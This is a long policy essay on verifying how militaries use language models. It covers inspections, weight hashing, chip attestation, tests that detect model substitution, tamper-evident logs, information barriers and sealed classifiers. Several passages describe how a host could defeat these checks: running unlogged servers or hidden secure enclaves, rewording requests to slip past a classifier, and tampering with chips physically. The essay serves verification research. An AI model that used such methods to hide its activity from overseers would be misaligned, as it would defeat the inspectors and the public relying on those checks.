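| Staff remove papers and cover equipment | Staff hide files from unrelated projects | The hidden files may include the disputed use |
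| Staff log off their computers | The relevant computers stay on | The computers hold both the evidence and the secrets |
| Inspectors choose buildings at random | Inspectors choose servers or log entries at random | The host may leave some off the list |
| A test shows only whether banned chemicals are present | An information barrier gives only an agreed answer about the records | Both sides have to trust the device |

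The third row shows the biggest difference. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists logging off computers and covering electronic equipment among the ordinary ways for a host to protect secrets, because inspectors are looking for chemicals. An inspector of military AI would need to examine the computers and equipment themselves.

Random selection can also miss small violations. If four of 400 servers were running a forbidden task, inspectors who picked 20 at random would miss all four about 81% of the time. They would do better to choose log entries from the hours around a disputed strike, but asking for those hours would reveal to the host what they suspected.

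The deadlines would have to change as well. A host with 12 hours' notice and another 108 hours of negotiation would have five days to edit its logs. A data center agreement would have to require hosts to preserve records continuously so that an inspector could demand them later. It would also need a clear prohibition to enforce, like the chemical convention's ban on all chemical weapons. No treaty forbids a military from running Claude or ChatGPT.

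Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more optimistic about inspecting data centers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count AI chips, install cameras and return to check that the chips had not moved. To monitor a deployed model, the researchers suggest keeping its weights inside a data center and watching that center closely. They acknowledge that this works only if the monitors know about every copy in use.

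Their main concern is large-scale AI development by rival states, which takes far more equipment than many military uses do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly limits its proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. One server with eight chips can run many capable models, and an intelligence office might need only a few such servers. Checks under an agreement could detect a country secretly training a new frontier model and still miss that office. The paper divides verification into checking the uses that a state declares and making sure that it has no undeclared ones. For small military deployments, ruling out undeclared uses would probably be harder than checking declared ones.

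Baker and colleagues also propose interviews and whistleblower programs, which need little new technology. Inspectors could ask several analysts separately how they had used a model and look for contradictions. But secrecy laws would bind the analysts, so the inspected state would have to authorize the interviews and promise not to punish truthful answers.

### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

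Even a legal right to inspect may go unused. Between 1997 and 2025, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has publicly accused both Russia and Iran of violating the convention.

An accusing state may have to reveal intelligence to explain where inspectors should look. If they find nothing, perhaps because the other side used the five days to clean up, the accused state can claim that it has been cleared. It can also demand an inspection in return. A state that is nearly certain of a violation may prefer sanctions, which don't require anyone's permission.

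Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have found less confrontational tools. After the poisonings of Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in Russia in 2020, Britain and Germany invited OPCW experts to examine samples. In 2021, 45 countries used the convention to put formal questions to Russia about Navalny. The invitations let Britain and Germany collect evidence on their own territory, and the questions put Russia's reply on record. An equivalent for military AI would be a formal right to ask a state which tasks it gives its models and to receive an answer by a deadline.

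A 1998 US law lets the president deny a request for an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention if the inspection might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exemption. Other members would probably treat a refusal as a violation. The United States would very likely reserve the same right under a future agreement on military AI, since inspectors would ask for much more sensitive information than the contents of a chemical store.

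The right to demand an inspection may deter violations even though nobody uses it. A government planning a secret chemical plant has to consider that inspectors could arrive within days. But nobody can measure violations that didn't happen, and the deterrent is weaker if governments believe their rivals will never request an inspection. A government that could delete its AI logs in an afternoon would also have less to fear from inspectors.

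### Declarations, shared reviews and incident reports

Since inspections are unlikely for now, most proposals rely on states and companies to volunteer information. A state could declare whether it uses language models in targeting, who reviews their output, how long it keeps the records and which office investigates mistakes. None of this would reveal a target or a source. Before the Iran war, the United States could have declared that Maven contained a language model and that its users had to check certain recommendations. Critics could later have compared that declaration with what happened.

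A state could lie in its declarations, and the history of biological weapons shows that this is a serious concern. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but in 1986 its members agreed to exchange information each year about laboratories and disease outbreaks. The Soviet Union took part while hiding an enormous biological weapons program. Its declarations did not expose the program and may have reassured some governments that should have been worried.

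A declaration about AI would be more useful if somebody inside the country could check it. The Pentagon's inspector general, for instance, could compare the American declaration with secret records and say publicly whether it was accurate. Foreign governments would still have to trust the inspector general, but they would not have to rely only on the officials who ran the system. This would not work in China, where no comparable office reports independently to the public.

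Governments could also compare how they carry out Article 36 reviews. Australia has already organized expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a 2024 paper about those meetings. For language models, lawyers from several countries could work on the same invented case, such as a system that summarizes reports about a compound that used to be a naval base, and compare which tests they would demand and which changes would require a new review.

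This would help smaller militaries, which may have no lawyers experienced with such systems, without revealing real deployments. A state could still describe an excellent procedure and skip it when a war began, but shared practice can make some omissions easier to notice. If ten countries agreed to keep the exact model version used in every test, an ally could ask an eleventh country why it had no such records.

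Companies may get voluntary standards too. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is preparing guidelines for businesses that work on military AI, according to *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are funding its new center on AI and security. That is encouraging, since the United States and Russia had voted against the General Assembly's resolution less than a year earlier. But funding research commits them to very little, and according to the article, UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the institute's new forum on military AI will do.

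Incident notification appeals more immediately to rival powers. Geiss pointed to a September 2026 proposal for an alert system through which the United States and China could warn each other of AI problems that threaten national security. If a faulty model produced a false warning of an attack, for example, one side could quickly explain the resulting troop movements, which would benefit both. A government has a strong reason to report that kind of incident, because failing to report it could start a war.

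A state has little reason to report a mistake like the one at Minab, because such mistakes bring legal liability and public anger. Nuclear accidents offer a partial precedent. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention on notifying each other of such accidents. The Soviet Union had at first said nothing about Chernobyl, but radiation detectors in Sweden picked up the fallout within two days, which forced it to respond. A language model's error leaves no signal that a neighboring country can measure, so other governments may never learn of it unless the state reports it or somebody leaks the records.

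## Proving which model is running

A government may lie or be mistaken about which model it uses, but the computers that run the model can supply evidence that is harder to fake. Some checks examine the weights file and the machine that loads it, and others examine the model's answers. Engineers designed most of these checks for customers who rent a model on somebody else's computers, so some of their assumptions fail on a classified network.

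### A fingerprint for the weights

A *hash* is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, gives a hash usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one of a model's trillion weights gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash, or to work out the weights from the hash. Anthropic could therefore give a Senate committee the hash of an approved Claude model without revealing anything about how the model works.

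Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new examples, adjusts the weights and so changes the hash. Compression also changes it. For example, 4-bit quantization, a common form of compression, rounds each weight to one of 16 levels to save memory. The compressed model may answer most questions in the same way as the original, but its hash is completely different. An inspector who finds a mismatch can't tell from the hash whether an engineer compressed the approved model or installed a competitor's. The Pentagon's testers would need to record a separate hash for every version they approve, including the compressed ones.

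The inspector also has to know what the hash covers. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original file untouched and store their changes in a small second file, which a check of the original alone would miss. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a badly designed hashing rule could let two very different models share a hash. This could happen if the rule didn't specify the order of the weights, or if the software took the hash too early while loading the model.

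Hashing a terabyte of model weights takes time, so *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes doing the calculation on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, which is faster than using an ordinary processor. But a matching hash proves only that someone has the right file. A different model may still be answering the analysts' queries.

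### How a chip reports what it has loaded

*Attestation* connects the hash to a particular machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps its memory encrypted and that the machine's administrator can't normally read or alter. Cloud companies sell this protection as *confidential computing*. The chip holds a secret key for signing reports, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but not forge one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) gives the basic report as Sign(Hash(code), nonce), where the nonce is a random number the verifier picks for each request.

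| Step | What happens | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The developer calculates the hash of the approved weights and gives it to the verifier | The developer, and the testers who say they approved that version |
| Measurement | The chip hashes the software it loads at startup, and that software hashes the weights | The chip's designer, and whoever wrote and reviewed the software |
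| Challenge | The verifier sends a fresh nonce | The verifier, who must choose a number nobody can predict |
| Signature | The chip signs the measurements together with the nonce | The manufacturer, which could certify a false key |
| Check | The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the references | The verifier, and whoever supplied the references for the other software |

The nonce stops the host from replaying an old report, but it doesn't show when the chip took its measurements. *RFC 9334*, a standard description of attestation, points out that a machine may sign values it collected at startup, and that its state can change immediately after it signs. A verifier would do better to request reports at irregular times than once a year.

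The graphics processor's own report doesn't cover the model's weights, which weakens the measurement step. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists items such as the driver version, the firmware version and whether the nonce matches. The chips therefore show only that a certain program is running, and that program reports the hash of the weights. In Duddu and He's design, the program hashes the weights once at startup and compares the result with the expected value. If a bug in the program makes this check faulty, the chip will still sign a genuine report.

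Large models also need several chips working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a process in which a verifier combines a report from the Intel processor with one from the Nvidia GPU, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after both reports pass. According to Intel, Nvidia's service checks the GPU against "golden measurements" that Nvidia stores. Because Nvidia both makes the chip and supplies the values that count as correct, this check gives little assurance to an inspector who distrusts Nvidia.

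Even a perfect report can show that a model was loaded without proving that it was used. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that attestation certifies what software a device has installed but doesn't guarantee what it computes afterward. A stronger method, *proof of execution*, produces signed evidence that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. Duddu and He include something similar for language models, tying each answer to the model, its standing instructions and the user's input. For an investigation like the one into the Minab strike, evidence about individual answers would be far more useful than a certificate from the day the server started.

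### Attestation without an internet connection

Many attestation systems need to contact the chip's manufacturer over the internet, which a classified network can't do. Even the local verifier in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* uses Nvidia's cloud services to get reference values and check whether a certificate is still valid. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an alternative for isolated systems called Trust Outpost, which stores that information on the customer's premises. A customer needs an agreement with Nvidia to use it. Somebody must also keep the stored information up to date, or the verifier might accept a chip whose firmware has a known flaw.

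Confidential computing slows a model modestly. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. On eight Nvidia chips, confidential computing slowed ordinary operation by 6.7%. It slowed the model by 33.4% when the auditors also used a tool that records the model's internal activity. The auditors could examine the model without taking away its weights, and the developer could confirm which tests they had run. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company whose platform the auditors used, so they have an interest in a good result, but they also published the larger slowdown and explained its cause.

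There is no public evidence that the Pentagon attests the models in Maven. The trial suggests that speed would not be a good reason to refuse attestation. The bigger obstacles are probably that some older machines lack the feature, Palantir would have to adapt software, and no one has the authority to demand the reports.

### Testing whether the answers fit the model

An inspector who can't examine the machine can still ask the model questions. Commercial customers have the same problem when a seller substitutes another model for the one advertised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the main substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed or fine-tuned version, or a model from a different developer. A seller might do this to save money, but on a military network a mistake seems more likely, such as an administrator restoring an old copy after a crash.

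Unofficial resellers face the greatest temptation to cheat. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at each of three resellers that claimed to provide models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They sent each service a set of questions and compared the replies with a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 services failed, and three more gave replies unusually far from those of the official version. They then tried the method on six services they had built, three of which secretly ran the wrong model. It wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. A second method, which compares the overall pattern of answers, wrongly flagged honest services nearly 5% of the time and missed almost 19% of substitutions.

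The failure rate among resellers can't be applied to Palantir, which has a known customer and a contract to lose. The study is more useful as a warning against judging a model's identity by the quality of its answers. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models scored almost the same on graduate-level science questions, 44.6% and 42.9%, but on hard mathematics the real model scored 14.4% and the apparent substitute 3.3%. An officer who used the model only to summarize reports might never notice such a swap.

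It is harder to detect a host that sends only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that needs only the text of the answers and a copy of the claimed model's weights. The auditor runs each answer through the claimed model to measure how unlikely that model would be to produce the wording. Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first corrects for any shared shift. The auditor then counts the answers that still score as very unlikely and raises an alarm if there are too many.

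The researchers tested this on 26 honest services running two open models, and on simulated mixtures that included real answers from other models. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate stayed below 7% for every honest service. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

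The three exceptions matter more for Maven than the average does. Each involved the previous release of the same model at the same size, and in one of them the test missed the substitution even with 400 requests. An old version of Claude or ChatGPT left running by accident would be this kind of substitute. The false-alarm rate also excludes services that openly add their own standing instructions. Palantir's platform probably adds such instructions to almost every request, so the low rate may not hold there.

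Access is also a problem. *API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, and only the developer and the host have ChatGPT's. Zhang and colleagues compared each service with the official one, but a model built for national security customers may have no public version to compare with. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes the same problem in the commercial market, where tests that use only a model's output are often not very robust and stronger tests need access that outsiders lack. The Pentagon's inspector general could get that access and run the tests from an ordinary Maven terminal, but the results would describe only the model running that day. To learn which model was running on February 28, the inspector general would have to test saved answers.

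### Recomputing saved answers

An inspector who has the weights and a good log can run the original request again and compare the results, which is a better test than judging an answer's style. The results usually won't match exactly, even if the model is the same. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same request 1,000 times, with its deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

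*DiFR* makes the comparison in a way that allows for rounding differences but almost nothing else. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible token a score ℓ. The software adds random noise g, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total, z = ℓ + T × g. The noise comes from a *seed*, a starting number that anyone can use to regenerate it. If the host saves the seed, the inspector can recalculate the totals and measure the gap between the highest total and the total for the token in the log. The gap is zero when the logged token has the highest total, and usually tiny when rounding changed the choice between tokens with nearly equal totals. Many large gaps mean that the model or its settings were different.

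Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, using about a million tokens for each setup. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the host was honest. The method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, compressing only the model's working memory. When the researchers allowed for honest hosts with different types of GPU, the basic version of the test could no longer detect a small temperature change in the largest model. That model had 30 billion weights, far fewer than many frontier models have, so somebody would need to repeat the experiment on a frontier-sized model before relying on these error rates.

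The host does no extra computing but must save the seeds. The inspector's computer can process a finished answer all at once, which is three to five times faster than writing it. Rechecking 300 answers would therefore take about as much computing as producing 60 to 100 new ones.

A faster version of the method compares summaries of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. But it proves less, because a dishonest host could write an answer with one model, run the text through the approved model afterward, and save a summary that looked correct. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a given model produced an answer, but it is too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would need about 23 days of preparation and 18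 days of proving.

Recomputing answers can also catch faults that attestation would miss. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug in its commercial service had gone unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the software from choosing the most likely token, so some English requests got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The weights were correct throughout, so a check of their hash would have passed.

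For a classified system, the inspector needs the weights, the secret requests and a suitable computer in one place. The Pentagon and its hosts already have all of these, so a cleared inspector could check the model without sending anything to the developer. The developer's hash would still be useful for showing that the inspector was comparing the answers with the right model.

### Sampling the log, and what the log leaves out

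An inspector can recompute a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If a fraction p of the answers comes from another model and the inspector checks n, the chance that the sample includes at least one answer from the other model is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% come from another model and the inspector checks 300, that chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If all 300 pass, the inspector can be fairly confident that the share is below 1%, but much less confident that it is zero, because a sample of 300 would include an answer from another model only 26% of the time if the share were 0.1%.

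These figures assume a perfect check. If the check recognized only 80% of the substituted answers, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 95% to 91%, which is tolerable. False alarms would be a bigger problem. A check that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers would produce about three false alarms in a sample of 300 honest answers, so the inspector would need a slower second test for flagged answers.

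The calculation fails if substituted answers never enter the log. Suppose analysts receive 100,000 answers in a month. The approved model writes 99,000 of them, and the software logs every one. A different model on another server writes the other 1,000, which are not logged. The true share of substituted answers is still 1%, but none are in the log, so even checking all 99,000 logged answers would not catch one.

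*Completeness* is assurance that the records shown to an inspector cover all use. One common precaution is to include the previous entry's hash in each log entry, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. This protects existing entries but doesn't ensure that the machine logs every use. Attestation doesn't ensure this either. Gloria Z points out that the operator of an attested machine could start a second protected environment on the same hardware, with a different model and no monitoring, and the report about the first environment would still be true.

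Inspectors could compare the logged work with the chips' total work, as measured by electricity meters or the chips' own counters. This works best for very large jobs. In Gloria Z's example, 100 of a data center's 10,000 GPUs go unreported, and they could do enough computing in about 100 days to exceed a proposed treaty's limit on training. An eight-chip server running a finished model draws only about 10 kilowatts, or 0.1% of the power of a 10-megawatt data center, and an ordinary change in the workload could hide it. An inspector could also demand a quick calculation that a chip can finish in time only if the approved weights already fill its memory, but this works only for chips the inspector knows about.

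Encryption could help with a proprietary model such as Claude. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design for customers' own machines in which the developer delivers encrypted weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation report matches an agreed policy. If nobody could run the model without getting a key from this service, its records would show every time a copy was started. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research into similar tools and lists protecting the company's model weights as one reason to adopt them.

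If Anthropic controlled the keys, it could refuse to let Claude start, which is close to the kill switch that the Pentagon feared. The Pentagon could run the key service itself and let an inspector read its records, but the inspector would then have to trust the Pentagon not to keep a spare key. Either way, the records would cover only the encrypted model, so an office could load an open model such as Nemotron without leaving a trace in the key service.

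### When the inspected party owns the machines

Confidential computing mainly protects a customer from a cloud company's staff and software. At a classified site, the inspected party may own the building, the machines and the cameras monitoring them. People with physical possession of confidential-computing chips have defeated their protections. Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attacks. *Security Model*, from the AI developer Cohere, describes an encrypted service and excludes attacks that require deep access to the hardware. Excluding these attacks is reasonable in a commercial data center with guards and locked cages, but an outside inspector of a military site can't ignore them.

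Attestation would convince some parties more than others. An inspector general usually wants to know whether the Pentagon's own staff made a mistake or broke a rule. Few offices would tamper with a chip to hide an outdated model, so attestation would be strong evidence. Anthropic has more reason for caution, since it would be checking a customer that had called it a threat. A rival government would have the least reason to believe the result. China, for example, would have to consider that Washington could press Intel or Nvidia, both American companies, to certify a false key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

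Hardware that both sides trust would reduce the problem. Several projects publish the designs of security chips for anyone to examine, though an inspector would still need to know that the factory had followed the design. The two sides could also jointly buy and guard a small group of computers and recompute samples there, which Baker and colleagues consider part of a workable system. They warn that many of the technologies they discuss still need to be built or tested against determined cheating. For a secret targeting system, the inspected state would have to send its requests to a machine it did not fully control.

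### What the integrator adds

Even if every identity check succeeds, the model's answer still depends on what Palantir's software sent with the question. Standing instructions might require the model to treat entries in the targeting database as confirmed, or to mention every conflict between sources. Neither instruction would change the model's weights or their hash.

Nvidia's design makes the application's developer responsible for prompts, access rules and logging. For Maven, that would be mainly Palantir, along with the military users who build their own tools. An attestation report could include a hash of the standing instructions, but only if someone chooses to include it. Gloria Z cites a security review of WhatsApp's private AI service, in which the firm Trail of Bits found that settings left out of the measurement were a major source of weaknesses. Maven has many more settings than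 a messaging app, and its users can add new ones without asking the company that trained the model.

Connected tools make a model's replies harder to reproduce. If the model searches a database before answering, its reply depends on what the database contained then. An inspector who reruns the request a month later might get a different answer because somebody has since corrected an entry. The log would therefore need to keep the retrieved text as well as the analyst's question. Without that text, recomputation could fail even though the right model had answered, and the inspector might wrongly suspect a substitution.

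Maven's users can switch models, so attesting one server also doesn't show where a request went. Each answer needs its own record of the model's hash, the standing instructions, the retrieved text, the seed and the tools the model used. Palantir's software could most naturally assemble that record, since it handles the request before and after the model does. But if Palantir alone assembled it, the inspector would be relying on Palantir's description of its own product. The host could provide a partial check by having the attested server sign each answer together with everything the server received. Palantir then couldn't alter the instructions in the log without invalidating the signature, although the signature wouldn't show whether the instructions were sensible or the analyst's request was permitted.

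## Checking how a model is used without revealing secrets

Even if every answer carried such a signature, someone would still have to judge whether the request that produced it was permitted. Reading the requests would often settle this, but the military will let few outsiders read them on a classified network. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the owner can't show them the design.

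### How an information barrier works

An *information barrier* is a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed result. Britain and Norway began developing one in 2007, in the first such research project between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a light, battery-powered box with a radiation detector attached. Plutonium gives off gamma rays, and their pattern depends on the mix of isotopes, which are forms of the element with different atomic weights. The box uses this pattern to calculate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and compares it with a threshold that both sides have agreed. Because the exact mix in a warhead may be secret, the box displays only "pass" or "fail".

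The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) first tried two prototypes in the field in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. The early versions measured substitute materials. In 2012 the team tested the box on real plutonium samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland. It then improved the calculations and tried them on standard samples in 2014. The box can now recognize weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but Norway and the United Kingdom call it a research tool and warn that using it in a real inspection would be difficult. Inspectors also want to know whether an object is a warhead, and a pass shows only that it contains weapons-grade plutonium.

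### Why both sides must trust the box

The host has to be sure that the box won't leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that its measurements are genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Each check makes the other harder. The box will probably stay with the host between inspections, which gives the host a chance to tamper with it. If the inspector took it home instead, the host would worry that its memory still held secrets.

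Joint design helps because each side can examine every part. The British and Norwegian engineers wrote the software in both an ordinary programming language and assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions, to see which version would be easier to check.

A measuring device that both sides trust can still measure the wrong thing. In a December 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegian inspectors were not allowed to see the building's plans or learn how the warhead container was made, and they left unsure whether the host could fool the detector. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a separate American and British exercise from about the same time, which showed how easily participants can lose confidence in the process.

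Glaser and colleagues also point out that once the two sides have agreed on a threshold, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating the box will miss.

### Comparing two objects without measuring either

An alternative comes from cryptography. Suppose Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. If all nine match, he can be fairly confident that the tenth does too, because Alice could have got away with rigging a pair only if it was the one he left uncounted. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but the random marbles hide what that number was.

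*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) applies the idea to warheads, using neutrons instead of marbles and a set of detectors around the inspected object. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with the "negative" of the picture a genuine warhead should produce. A beam of neutrons then passes through the object and adds the real picture. If the object is genuine, the two cancel out and leave a uniform gray, which contains no useful information about the design. The inspector chooses at the last minute which loaded detectors to use on which object, so a host that prepared a special negative for a fake would have to guess right every time. Slides by Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

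At first, only computer simulations supported the method, showing that it could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues later used the method to compare real objects.

Experts at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found a serious gap in the method. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) note that it shows only that objects match a reference. Unless the inspector has another reason to believe the reference is a warhead, every object could match perfectly and still be an empty container. The experts did like the inspector's last-minute choice, which they thought could strengthen many other kinds of inspection.

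No physical signal, such as gamma radiation, distinguishes a forbidden request from a permitted one, so a device has to classify the text itself. A workable scheme for AI would need a log that the host can't secretly edit, a program that labels each request, a report that reveals very little, and people who can examine disputed cases.

### A log that shows tampering

The host saves every request and reply, adds a random number to each entry and calculates a hash of the result. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. At the end of each day the host gives the final hash to the inspector. That hash reveals nothing about the requests, but if anyone later changes or deletes an entry, the remaining log will no longer produce it. The random numbers stop the inspector from guessing a short request,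 hashing the guess and looking for a match.

The host can later reveal one entry and prove that it was in the log all along. For a log of 10 million entries, the proof takes about 24 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method, cryptographic escrow, in which a country commits to its full account at the start and reveals parts of it as talks progress.

If the Pentagon had given a Senate committee such a hash on the evening of the Minab strike, the committee could have detected any later changes to that day's exchanges. The Pentagon could still have destroyed the exchanges, but then it would have had to explain why it couldn't produce records it had already committed to.

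The hash covers only what went into the log, so the scheme still needs a way to show that the log is complete, as discussed earlier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all data that enters or leaves a group of AI computers, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. An inspector could compare those fingerprints with the log, and a request that appeared in only one of them would need an explanation. The method provides raw evidence of what the computers did, and others would have to decide whether it was allowed.

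### A sealed classifier

Scher and Thiergart suggest that one country write a classifier and another country run it. The classifier reads every input and output but can send back only a tiny amount of information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee could use computers with no outside connection to look at whatever the classifier rejects. The classifier would probably add less than 10% to the cost of running the model. A domestic version could use a classifier from the Pentagon's inspector general or an independent auditor. Claude Gov's monitor already scored prompts, but no outside party is known to receive the scores.

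The classifier could run on attested hardware or in a jointly guarded room. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply and guard the computers in the room while the host controls everything that leaves the building, including radio waves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers confidential computing better suited to limited tasks on one graphics processor, such as running a small classifier, than to a whole training cluster. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft cloud service that already runs a language model in protected hardware. The service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. An inspector could use a similar policy to confirm that the host was running the agreed classifier.

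The report should contain only totals. One yes-or-no label for each of 10 million requests adds up to more than a megabyte, enough to smuggle out a long secret document if the classifier's author had designed the labels as a code. A single total between zero and 10 million carries at most three bytes of information. Even a total can reveal something, because a sudden jump in requests might mean that an attack is coming. The host would therefore want to wait weeks before releasing it.

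Scher and Thiergart want to hide the classifier from the host country that runs it, because a host that knew how it worked could learn to word requests to get past it. But a host that can't examine the classifier has reason to worry that an apparently harmless program could reveal secrets, such as whether anyone has asked about a particular submarine. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host check that each test releases very little information, and that the approved software limit what the tests may do. This makes large-scale theft difficult, but even one well-chosen bit of information could be valuable.

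Within one government, a reasonable solution would be for the inspector general's staff to examine the classifier without showing it to the officers whose requests it screens. Rival governments have no such intermediary, so they would probably have to agree on an open classifier and accept that the host could study it.

### One to two years, and three hurdles

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of sealed classifiers as medium and estimate that they need one to two years of development. That estimate is reasonable for the classifier itself, because companies already filter requests to ChatGPT and Claude in much the same way. They estimate that proving such classifiers are running will take one to four years, and doing so may require more secure chips. The work is from 2025 at the latest, so the shorter period has passed or nearly passed, but no military has announced that it uses such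 a classifier for outside inspection.

The host has to send all relevant traffic through the classifier. To ensure this, the researchers suggest keeping the weights inside one data center and allowing a chip to work only on requests that the classifier has already seen. The second measure would be hard to accept on a targeting system, because if the classifier crashed during an attack, the model would stop too. This would create the kind of kill switch the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. A classifier that reads the log afterward avoids this problem, but it depends on the log.

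The two sides also have to define a violation clearly enough for a program to detect it. A ban on all cybersecurity uses would be easier to enforce than a ban on offensive cyber operations, but it would stop the military from using the model to defend its own networks.

Finally, people have to check the flagged requests, because no classifier is perfect. Scher and Thiergart consider this step critical but admit it may be difficult to do without leaking secrets.

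### The six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues place such tools in a larger system. They describe six largely independent ways, which they call layers, to check a country's use of AI chips. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. They had much larger projects in mind, so not every layer suits a small classified deployment.

| Layer | How it works | What it could add for a small classified deployment |
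|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips sign records of the models, inputs and outputs they process | A trustworthy log for the classifier to read, if nobody has broken into the chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy some of the data passing between chips | Signs of unlogged work on the machines they are attached to |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signals | Very little, because the deployment could hide within the margin of error |
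| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Knowledge of a project's purpose |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Knowledge of purpose and of how people used the answers |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Evidence that needs no cooperation from the host but is hard to show to others |

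Of these, the researchers think only the chip features and network taps might work for small deployments. They doubt the three layers based on people would be reliable, because a small deployment needs few staff, who could keep a secret. That reasoning fits a hidden server better than it fits Maven, which has tens of thousands of users. A forbidden project inside Maven might still involve only five users, but they would know its purpose, which a chip can't record.

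The technical layers also need more work. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the security features of current AI chips, and the best network taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips.

### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

A sealed classifier requires both sides to trust a machine. A zero-knowledge proof replaces some of that trust with a mathematical check, as in the example of Alice's buckets. The host would commit to the log and the classifier, run the classifier on every entry, and publish the total with a proof that it had done the calculation correctly. The inspector could check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing any requests.

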